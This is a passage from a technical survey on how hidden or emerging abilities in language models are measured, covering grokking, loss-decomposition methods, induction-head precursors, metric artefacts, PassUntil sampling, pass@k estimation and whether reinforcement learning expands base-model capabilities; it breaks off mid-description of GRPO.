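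The result also does little to help developers predict when a jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted the jump.

Grokking depends on conditions that are unusual in language model pretraining. It disappeared when Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay and used no other regularization, and the gap between training and test loss closed when there was enough training data. A language model is mostly trained on new text, rather than repeatedly on the same few thousand sums. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tracked wave-like number representations with periods of 2, 5 and 10 during language pretraining and found that they strengthened smoothly from the start.

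### Many sudden drops inside one smooth curve

Average pretraining loss can hide learning in language models because it can fall steadily while individual skills jump, stall or get worse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that Pythia-160M's loss fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000. Over the same period, the model's accuracy at identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something dropped below chance and then recovered.

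*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding such events without choosing a skill in advance. POLCA tracks the loss on each token separately instead of averaging over all tokens. It also divides the change in each token's loss among different directions in which the parameters move, because predicting one token may require several skills that the model learns at different times.

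If θₜ stands for all the parameters at checkpoint t, the share of the change in loss on token x that belongs to direction b is approximately

(b · ∇L(x; θₜ)) × (b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)).

The first factor is the slope of the loss along b, and the second is how far training moved the parameters along b. With a slope of −2 and a movement of 0.1, the method attributes a fall of 0.2 in the loss to that direction. The full method also corrects for curvature. It uses the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply, then groups tokens whose losses along a direction change at similar times.

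Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer (ones, tens and so on), but not the sums that needed a carry, as when 7 + 8 puts a 1 into the next column. The highest share of carry tokens in any group was 51% with this method and 97% with POLCA. After step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, 36% of the POLCA groups had a sudden drop, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

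Comparing the best groups somewhat favours POLCA, because it forms a new set of groups for every direction and so has more chances to produce a pure one. But finding the carry group took little searching, since it already appeared in the second direction, where 90% of its tokens involved carries.

They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that fitted a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Some progress may therefore not show in the total loss, because movement along one direction helps some tokens and hurts others.

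A sudden drop along one direction is not itself an ability that a researcher could bring out, because the model's output depends on all the directions together. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not test whether an intervention could make a model carry digits correctly before it did so in its ordinary answers. Their method also needs very frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment), and they have applied it only to small models.

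### Attention heads that form before copying

Researchers can follow one precursor in larger, publicly available models because they already know which ability it supports. A transformer's attention patterns come from components called attention heads, and two types of head together let a model continue a repeated sequence. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the internal state of the token after it. An induction head then uses that information to find the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared. If "K R" appeared earlier and the text has reached "K" again, the induction head finds the "R" and makes "R" the likely next token.

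Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for both types in public checkpoints of Pythia and two generations of OLMo. Howe measured the copying advantage as how much lower the model's error was on a repeated random sequence, in the same units as pretraining loss. The precursor counted as formed at a previous-token score of 0.10, and the ability counted as present at a copying advantage of 2, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about seven.

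| Model family | Last checkpoint before copying | Previous-token score | Copying advantage | Copying present by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion tokens | 0.37 | 0.02 | about 2.1 billion |
| OLMo-1 | 8 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion tokens | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

The order was the same in all three families, but the length of the gap is harder to judge. The 8-billion-token checkpoint of OLMo-1 already had an advantage of 0.71, which doubles the probability of the right token, so copying had partly formed by then. In OLMo-2, copying was absent at 1 billion tokens, but the next checkpoint Howe reports is at 21 billion, so copying may have appeared soon after the first checkpoint.

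To get finer timings, Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starts. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps earlier. Models that formed the head earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean the same order). Training loss ranked the runs just as well, but only 50 steps before copying appeared. When Howe halved the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, the gap between the head forming and copying appearing became 2.27 times as long. This suggests that the models still had something to learn after the head formed.

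The most informative experiment used a language in which a previous-token head helps with ordinary prediction, even without repetition. Howe trained ten models on it under conditions that prevented them from learning induction. All ten formed a previous-token head, but none learned to copy. The head is therefore only part of what copying requires, so finding one doesn't show that a model can copy. Howe removed these false positives by also requiring a small early improvement in copying itself.

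### The same training with different random starts

Howe's 30 models learned to copy within a fairly narrow range of steps, but Baherwani and colleagues found that onsets in Pythia varied much more between random starts. Larger models learned to finish a repeated string earlier on average, and at 160 and 410 million parameters all ten runs learned it. Different prompts for the same task also began to work at different times within a run, so average performance over many prompts can rise gradually even if performance on each prompt jumps.

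In their artificial version of the problem, a one-layer transformer solves sparse parity puzzles. It reads 16 bits and outputs 16 more, each of which depends on the parity of 3 input bits. The overall loss stayed flat for long stretches, with sharp drops in between. In the drop they examined closely, the network learned one output bit, and the attention of two heads narrowed to the relevant input bits at the same time. The order in which the network learned the output bits varied with the random initialization.

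When Baherwani and colleagues pushed attention towards the right inputs during training, the plateaus disappeared. In a harder version, where each output bit depended on 8 inputs, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but training with the push succeeded in under 1,000. The delay evidently came from finding the right inputs, since computing the parity was easy afterwards. The push supplied the inputs the network had failed to find, and the network then learned the rest by further training, so this is not elicitation.

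Gopalani and Hu measured that search directly in their one-layer transformer, which adds neighbouring numbers. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss hardly fell and the overall score remained poor, but the share of attention on the right numbers rose steadily. The network could already do the easy part of the task, which was to copy the first input as the first output. In the other positions, it tended to repeat the same number.

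Chance also affects comparisons between models of different sizes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks, runs from different random starts fall into two groups, successes and failures. The proportion of successes rises with model size, and the rise can be gradual. If 20% of runs succeed at one size and 80% at the next, a researcher with one run at each size may well see the ability appear suddenly. Chance could also create an apparent gap between naive prompting and fine-tuning if each were tested on a different run, so researchers comparing when an ability first appears under each method should use the same run for both.

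### Parts of a skill and hidden skills

Lacking one internal component can stop a model from developing an ability at all, but having that component doesn't provide everything else the ability needs. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, showed this for grammar in BERT, a type of language model trained to fill in blanked-out words. During a steep fall in loss, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The models improved sharply at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones only afterwards. When Chen and colleagues penalised those links throughout training, the more complex grammatical abilities never developed. When they rewarded the links, the loss improved early on, but the models ended up worse.

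In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar order in ordinary prompted tasks. They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, requires making the "-ing" form and putting it in capitals. The combinations mostly emerged after their parts. When a model can do both steps separately but not together, this order doesn't show whether it is missing only a better prompt or hasn't learned to pass the result of one step to the next.

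Sometimes the missing part is the output layer, which makes a hidden ability more plausible. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000 of its pretraining, and the model preferred "is" to "are". When they passed the same internal state through the finished model's output layer, "are" was preferred. Probes confirmed that the early model already represented the subject as plural, but its own output layer did not yet use that information properly. However, the replacement layer came from later training, as did the patched components in earlier experiments.

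The image experiment led to a stronger claim than any of these, because under stronger prompting its networks drew complete small blue circles from a fairly definite training step onwards. Gradual measures can't identify such a step. The share of attention on the right inputs may rise from near 0 to 0.8, but the curve doesn't show at which value the network became able to do the task.

Precursors are more useful for forecasting. In OLMo-2, the previous-token head at 1 billion tokens was a good sign that the model would later learn to copy, but Howe did not test whether a small intervention could make that checkpoint copy.

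## Measuring success rates too small for ordinary tests

Researchers can find progress behind a flat score by looking inside the network or by measuring the score more finely. A benchmark usually takes one answer per question, so on a test of 1,000 questions the smallest possible score above zero is 0.1%. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will score zero on that test 99% of the time, and a researcher would need about 300,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a single success. A test's resolution is the smallest difference in success rate it can detect. Some reported jumps may only mark the point where a slowly growing success rate became large enough for the test's resolution.

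### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For a five-token answer, steady progress on single tokens looks like this:

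| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps, while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Real tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but GPT-3's results roughly matched the table. They tested four versions, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the larger sizes. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, remove or change to reach the right answer, the improvement became smooth. When they generated more test questions and scored them exactly, every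 model, including the smallest, did better than chance.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. The researchers also deliberately created an apparent jump in some small image networks. The networks' error fell smoothly as their size increased, but when the researchers counted only the images reproduced with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

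Adding test questions gives better evidence about latent capabilities than changing the metric, because it doesn't change what counts as success. Edit distance gives partial credit, and a model can earn some without being able to multiply two-digit numbers. The last digit of 34 × 27 depends only on 4 × 7, so a model that knows the one-digit times table can get it right. A smooth curve under edit distance may therefore reflect simpler skills that come before two-digit multiplication. Schaeffer and colleagues say that some reported jumps are artefacts, and that their results don't rule out real ones.

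### Sampling until an answer passes

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object that a new metric does not explain why exact-match scores rise so suddenly, and that exact match is often what people care about. They kept exact match and measured smaller success rates by sampling more answers to each question. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers from the model and checks each one with a program until r answers have passed. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. For example, if r = 1 and the first success comes on attempt 400, the estimate is 0.25%.

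Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after 100,000 attempts on most tasks, or 10,000 on programming problems. Easy questions need few attempts, which leaves more for hard ones, but a low r makes the estimates rough. With r = 1, the estimates are also too high on average, because one lucky early success ends the sampling. A question with a true success rate of 1% gets an average estimate of 4.7% with r = 1 and 1.9% with r = 2.

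The probability that a model gives to one correct answer can be computed without sampling, but it can understate the model's success rate. A programming problem has many correct solutions, and even the string "123" can be split into tokens in several ways, each with its own probability.

To predict how the success rate grows with size, Hu and colleagues started from the known scaling law for loss. The loss on a token falls with the number of parameters N roughly as a constant times N^(−a), plus a remainder for whatever is unpredictable in the text. They assumed that this remainder is close to zero for the tokens of a correct answer, and that all of those tokens improve at the same rate a. Since loss is the negative logarithm of probability, multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives a success rate of

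s(N) = exp(−c · N^(−a)),

where c is the sum of the tokens' constants. Taking logarithms twice gives log(−log s) = log c − a · log N, a straight line that is easy to check against data.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and text. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and on two BIG-Bench tasks, which involve working out dates and naming a film from a row of emojis. Success rates rose steadily with model size from lows of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They fitted the scaling law to the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the success rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter model in two ways, from the average over the whole test and from a separate curve for each question.

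| Test and model series | Measured | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Dates, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji films, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Separate curves for each problem help because problems differ so much. On one HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% at 1.5 billion parameters. On another, the rate was zero up to 0.2 billion parameters and only 0.8% at 1.5 billion.

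The best-known result is the forecast in the first row, which missed by 0.05% of the measured value. The other seven forecasts missed by between 1.7% and 21%. The best-known forecast also relied on more than sampling, because Hu and colleagues estimated the success rate from the loss on a reference solution where small models had too few successes to fit a curve. It was also a short extrapolation, since the largest model has only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest.

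The result on the date puzzles is arguably more impressive. The test had 47 questions, so a model with a success rate of 0.35% would usually get none right if it answered each question once. The law predicted that rate to within 10%, even without the separate curves.

### A smooth law that looks like a jump

The law can produce an apparent jump. Suppose a model with 0.1 billion parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and one with 0.4 billion succeeds once in 1,000. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 11.5 and 6.9, so making the model four times larger multiplied the negative logarithm by 0.6. According to the law, every further fourfold increase in size multiplies it by 0.6 again.

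| Parameters (billions) | −ln(success rate) | Success rate | Expected score on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.5 | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 6.9 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1.6 | 4.1 | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| 6.4 | 2.5 | 8% | 8 |
| 25.6 | 1.5 | 22% | 22 |

If the five models answered each of 100 questions once, they would typically score 0, 0, 2, 8 and 22, and the ability would seem to appear somewhere above a billion parameters. The test would not show the largest relative improvement, which is a hundredfold increase between the two smallest models, because both typically score 0.

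These forecasts are sensitive to errors in the smallest rates. If the first model's true rate were twice the measured rate, the prediction for the largest model would drop from 22% to 17%, and if it were half the measured rate, the prediction would rise to 29%. Errors of that size are easy to make with only one or two successes per question.

### Curves that speed up

Hu and colleagues also used eight tasks in which a model has to infer an odd rule from four examples, such as rewriting the date 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, success rose faster with model size than the law would give, as if the exponent a were growing, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

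Hu and colleagues proved that when each step of a task follows the scaling law, growth in the success rate for the whole task slows down, though one might expect it to speed up. The chance of completing every step is the product of the separate chances. Steps that improve quickly soon stop mattering, and the slowest one then limits progress.

The researchers propose instead that a model contains several methods for the same task, and the best one determines its success. Suppose one method succeeds 0.09% of the time at 0.1 billion parameters and improves slowly, reaching 1% at 25.6 billion. A second succeeds 2 times in a billion at the smaller size but improves much faster, reaching 29% at the larger. Almost all the successes of the two smallest models in the worked example would come from the slow method, and a curve fitted to them would predict 1% for the largest model instead of 29%. A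 two-method curve fit the data better, but it has more free parameters, and the researchers describe their test of the idea as superficial.

If they are right, a small model's rare successes may come from a different method than a large model's frequent ones. It would then be misleading to say the small model has an early form of the large model's ability, even though the success rate rises smoothly with model size.

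### Luck and the chance floor

A success rate of 1 in 100,000 can also result from luck. Random guesses at four-digit sums are right about once in 18,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 emoji questions because the film's title was a common word, such as "it", which even a poor model will eventually write. Small and large models passed those questions about equally often.

A success rate that rises with model size makes luck less likely but doesn't exclude it, since a larger model might write plausible-looking numbers more often. A better check would be to score the answers to each question against the solution to a different one. The success rate should fall sharply if the model has some grasp of the task, and stay about the same if it was guessing. This applies Harding and Sharadin's requirement that answers depend on the question.

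Small improvements are even harder to detect on multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. PassUntil doesn't help here, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that knows nothing will pass within a few attempts. Detecting a rise from 25% to 25.1% with reasonable confidence would take about 750,000 answers.

Tests with open answers can have a floor too. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports how Delphi, a series of open models trained with increasing amounts of computation, performed on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Across a several-hundredfold range of computation, the smaller models solved only 0.5 to 2% of the problems. The paper's fitted curve is flat at 2.5% up to a certain point, then rises. Many of the answers are small whole numbers, so much of that floor is probably due to guessing,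 and measuring it more precisely would reveal little about mathematical ability.

### Jumps that remain under finer metrics

Other jumps remain when researchers score probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, such as the threshold that Du and colleagues found on exam questions. However, the Brier score they also measured did improve before the threshold. This score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the options and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

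Du and colleagues point out that this early improvement need not involve any knowledge. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident, and before the threshold the models did no better than 0.75. This weakens another result of Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that jumps by LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Some of that smooth improvement may also have come from the models becoming less overconfident.

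Zhao and colleagues tested the metric explanation on repeated training runs. They made 80 copies of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset the last attention layer and output layer of each to random values, and trained them on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. One group of copies scored near zero because they never learned to give a valid option, while the other reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The copies still fell into two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. The groups differed mostly in whether they had learned the answer format, so the split is a real difference in behaviour but not a jump in knowledge.

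The Pythia jumps that Baherwani and colleagues studied cannot come from multiplying token probabilities, because the correct answer was a single token. But a faint rise may have preceded them, since a probability that climbed from one in a million to one in a thousand would still look "very small" on an ordinary graph. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases and not others, which seems right.

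### Forecasting from near zero since 2023

Later work has supported the form of the law at success rates that ordinary tests can measure. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used the same equation with training computation in place of model size. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks, rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counted as zero. Forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times more computation were off by two percentage points on average. However, they left out every model that scored less than five points above chance because these scores were too noisy, so their results do not show whether the law holds at a success rate of 1 in 100,000.

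The reliability of a forecast also depends on how far it extrapolates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a related law to GSM8K, and its estimates stabilised only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance varies with pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases.

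Van Adrichem and colleagues avoid measuring near-zero success rates by making the questions easier. In their most accurate version, a stronger model that can see the worked solution influences each token of the answer by an adjustable amount. They measured accuracy at many levels of help, fitted a single curve relating accuracy to the amounts of help and training, and used it to predict accuracy without help. Using Delphi models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computation, they forecast the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within three points. A curve fitted to the smaller models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low.

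Help from a stronger model is good for forecasting and, unlike fine-tuning, does not change the tested model's parameters. But success with this help is weak evidence of a latent capability, because the help contains part of the answer, and with enough of it the stronger model does nearly all of the task.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the questions unchanged and tries to get more out of a limited number of samples. It spends most of the sampling budget on the hardest questions, as PassUntil does, then estimates how difficulty is spread over the whole test by assuming that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its predictions of pass@k for large k were more accurate than those of earlier methods, which mostly extended a straight line through the results for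 small k.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution, though. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that n answers per problem cannot determine pass@k for k greater than n without such an assumption, however many problems the test has. For example, a score of 1% on a test with one answer per problem is consistent with very different values of pass@100. If every problem has a 1% success rate, pass@100 is 63%. If the model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, pass@100 is 1%.

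It can be unclear which of two weak models is more capable. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models that each scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. The models' ranking by average accuracy was almost unrelated to their ranking by pass@50, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in 50 attempts. A model that reliably solves a few problems can have a higher average accuracy but a lower pass@50 than one that occasionally solves many.

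### What a rare success can mean

Suppose two base models each give the right answer to 34 × 27 in one of a thousand outputs. The first nearly always continues with another worksheet question, but when it does answer, it answers 918. The second always answers, but its guesses are spread over hundreds of numbers of about the right size. PassUntil gives both a success rate of 0.1%. The first model can multiply, though naive prompting fails to bring this out, while the second has at best a rough idea of the product. To tell them apart, a researcher could count how many of the thousand outputs contain an answer and calculate what share of those answers are correct.

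For the programming problems and date puzzles, the second of the three readings, that the ability is half formed, fits best. Success rates grew gradually over a wide range of model sizes, and the small models sometimes wrote programs that passed every check, which is hard to do by luck. The method cannot have taught the models anything, because sampling does not train them. The emoji films support this reading less well, since some of the successes had to be discarded as guesses. Accelerated emergence also leaves open whether small and large models solve a task in the same way.

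These results do not show the kind of hidden ability that Park and colleagues found. Their image networks drew small blue circles reliably once the prompt was strong enough. A model with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 still fails almost every time, and a user would need a way to recognise the one correct answer. Hu and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes, not checkpoints of one network. PassUntil measures the result of ordinary prompting more precisely but does not improve it, so it does not change the point at which a model reaches a success threshold such as 80%.

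## What repeated sampling shows about base models and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can turn a correct answer that a model gives once in a hundred attempts into its usual answer. Repeated sampling is therefore a natural way to check what the training added. If the base model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may only have made that solution likelier, but if only the trained model solves it, the training may have taught it something. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for many models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and concluded that RLVR mostly shifts probability among solutions the base model could already produce. Several later studies report exceptions, and the comparison has weaknesses that affect the evidence on both sides.

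### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to draw five answers and see whether any is right, but the result depends heavily on luck. Researchers therefore draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. Unlike PassUntil, this method fixes the number of attempts in advance.

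Suppose a model answers 23 + 34 ten times and is right twice. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten answers, 56 include only wrong ones, so the estimated pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Using the observed 20% success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 67%. Unlike the counting method, which is correct on average, this shortcut gives too low an estimate on average.

The formula does little to reduce noise when k equals n. There is then only one way to choose k answers from the n sampled, so a problem scores 1 if any answer was right and 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, typically 128, 256 or 1,024, so the right-hand end of the curve, which their argument relies on, is also the noisiest part. AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, has 30 problems a year, so a single lucky answer can add 3.3 percentage points.

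### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. They used six mathematics benchmarks, from school problems to AIME 2024, and gave both versions the same prompt without worked examples. The trained models led with one attempt (k = 1). The base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Programming problems and problems with pictures gave similar curves, though the starting models in those tests had already been trained to follow instructions.

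The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

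The paper reports that this run raised training-set pass@1 from 26.1 to 42.5, but 26.1 is the score after 150 steps. Measured from the base model, pass@1 rose more than fourfold. Over the same run, pass@256 fell by only three points on the training problems and five on the new ones, so the range of problems the model could solve shrank much less than its reliability grew. The loss also depends on the algorithm, since three of the six that the researchers compared matched or very slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the new problems.

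The trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models had missed. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so a low value means the base model gives the text a high probability. The trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to those of the base model's own more likely answers. This check covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can easily hide an unlikely but decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token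 solution has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it adds only 0.007 to the average loss, even though the base model would take that step about once in a thousand tries.

A better reason to take the comparison seriously is that it can show when training has expanded a model's capabilities. The researchers tested a model trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and its curve stayed above the base model's at every k.

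### Right answers with wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. A base model with incoherent reasoning could therefore answer some problems correctly by chance in a thousand attempts.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind every right answer to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. So luck does not explain most of the solved problems. But a problem passes this check if a single solution is valid, even if twenty others reached the same answer by accident.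 The check therefore does not measure the share of right answers that come with wrong reasoning, which is needed to correct a pass@k curve.

Even a solution that the paper prints as correct is doubtful. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model's final method is sound, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73.

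As a further check, the researchers asked the base model for immediate answers and removed the AIME problems it sometimes solved this way. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked much the same. The programming results are probably the best evidence against lucky guessing, because they depend so little on luck.

### The choice of k and of sampling settings

The pass@k curves of a base model and its trained version can cross even if training removes no ability. For example, a base model might solve one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%. If training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%, average pass@1 rises from 3% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%. The trained model can still solve the second problem, but 256 attempts usually fail to produce a correct solution. With 10,000 attempts, both models would score about 100%.

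Results also depend on the sampling temperature. At low temperatures the sampler mostly picks the most likely tokens, and at high temperatures it picks unlikely ones more often. Yue and colleagues used 0.6 for both the base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning. Above 1.0, the base model became incoherent and its scores dropped. Training had made the other model's output less varied, so the researchers raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its scores improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher, so the loss of variety explains only part of the difference.

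They also used a top-p of 0.95, so at each step the sampler draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside that set cannot appear, however large k is. Since RLVR concentrates probability on fewer tokens, the cutoff may remove more of the trained model's alternatives than of the base model's. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found that raising the temperature or top-p improved their trained models' scores at large k, and they advise caution in treating pass@k as the limit of what a model can do.

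### Problems that only the trained model solves

Cheng and colleagues also found a task on which RLVR seems to add something. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 92,000 problems from six fields, including logic puzzles. Both trained models solved more zebra puzzles than their base models at large k. In these puzzles, the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and what each person owns. The smaller trained model levelled off after about 32 attempts, but the larger one kept improving over the whole range. On AIME, the curves for the trained and base models with 7 billion parameters crossed at k = 64, similar to the crossing in the work of Yue and colleagues, while the curves for the 32-billion-parameter models never crossed.

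Their explanation is that pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics and code but few puzzles of this sort. In separate runs, mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from another field, whereas logic, program simulation and questions about tables improved mainly with training in the same field. That fits the idea that RLVR brings out familiar skills and teaches unfamiliar ones. But some of the gain from training on puzzles may consist of learning the answer format. Models that other groups had trained mostly on mathematics scored about 1% or less on zebra puzzles, even with partial credit, which suggests that they often failed to give an answer the grader could read.

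Agents, which act in several steps instead of answering at once, are a different sort of exception. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) let a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model search a small set of paragraphs up to five times per attempt. The most interesting questions had the form "What is the nationality of the director of this film?" The agent has to find the director before it can search for the nationality. Extra attempts can't replace that second search, so the researchers measured how success changed with both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each.

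After reinforcement learning on 200 questions, the agent scored 33.5% at k = 1, slightly below its starting model's 36.3%. The curves crossed near k = 4, and at k = 64 the trained agent led by 81% to 77%, the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. But the test had 100 questions, and the lead comes from five questions gained and one lost. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not include, the agent gained three problems and lost three.

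The evidence is stronger for the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the starting model on expert searches for the same 200 questions, and it solved only 73 of the test questions. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned copy missed, while the copy solved one that the agent missed. The fine-tuned copy also repeated itself more. In 64 attempts at each question, it produced about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the starting model and 45 for the reinforcement learning agent.

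Zhai and colleagues describe their result as an expansion of what the agent can do at any number of attempts, but 64 attempts can't establish that. A question with no success in 64 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 4.6%, at the usual 95% confidence. They suggest that training shifts probability towards search strategies the starting model already used, especially those that lead to better reasoning about the search results. Such a shift can easily widen a gap at large k. For example, raising a success rate from 0.5% to 3% lifts pass@64 from 27% to 86%. If this is what happened, training made rare solutions likelier, as it did in the mathematics models, and the two cases differ mainly in how rare the solutions were before training.

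### Why training needs an occasional success

The usual RLVR algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage,

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

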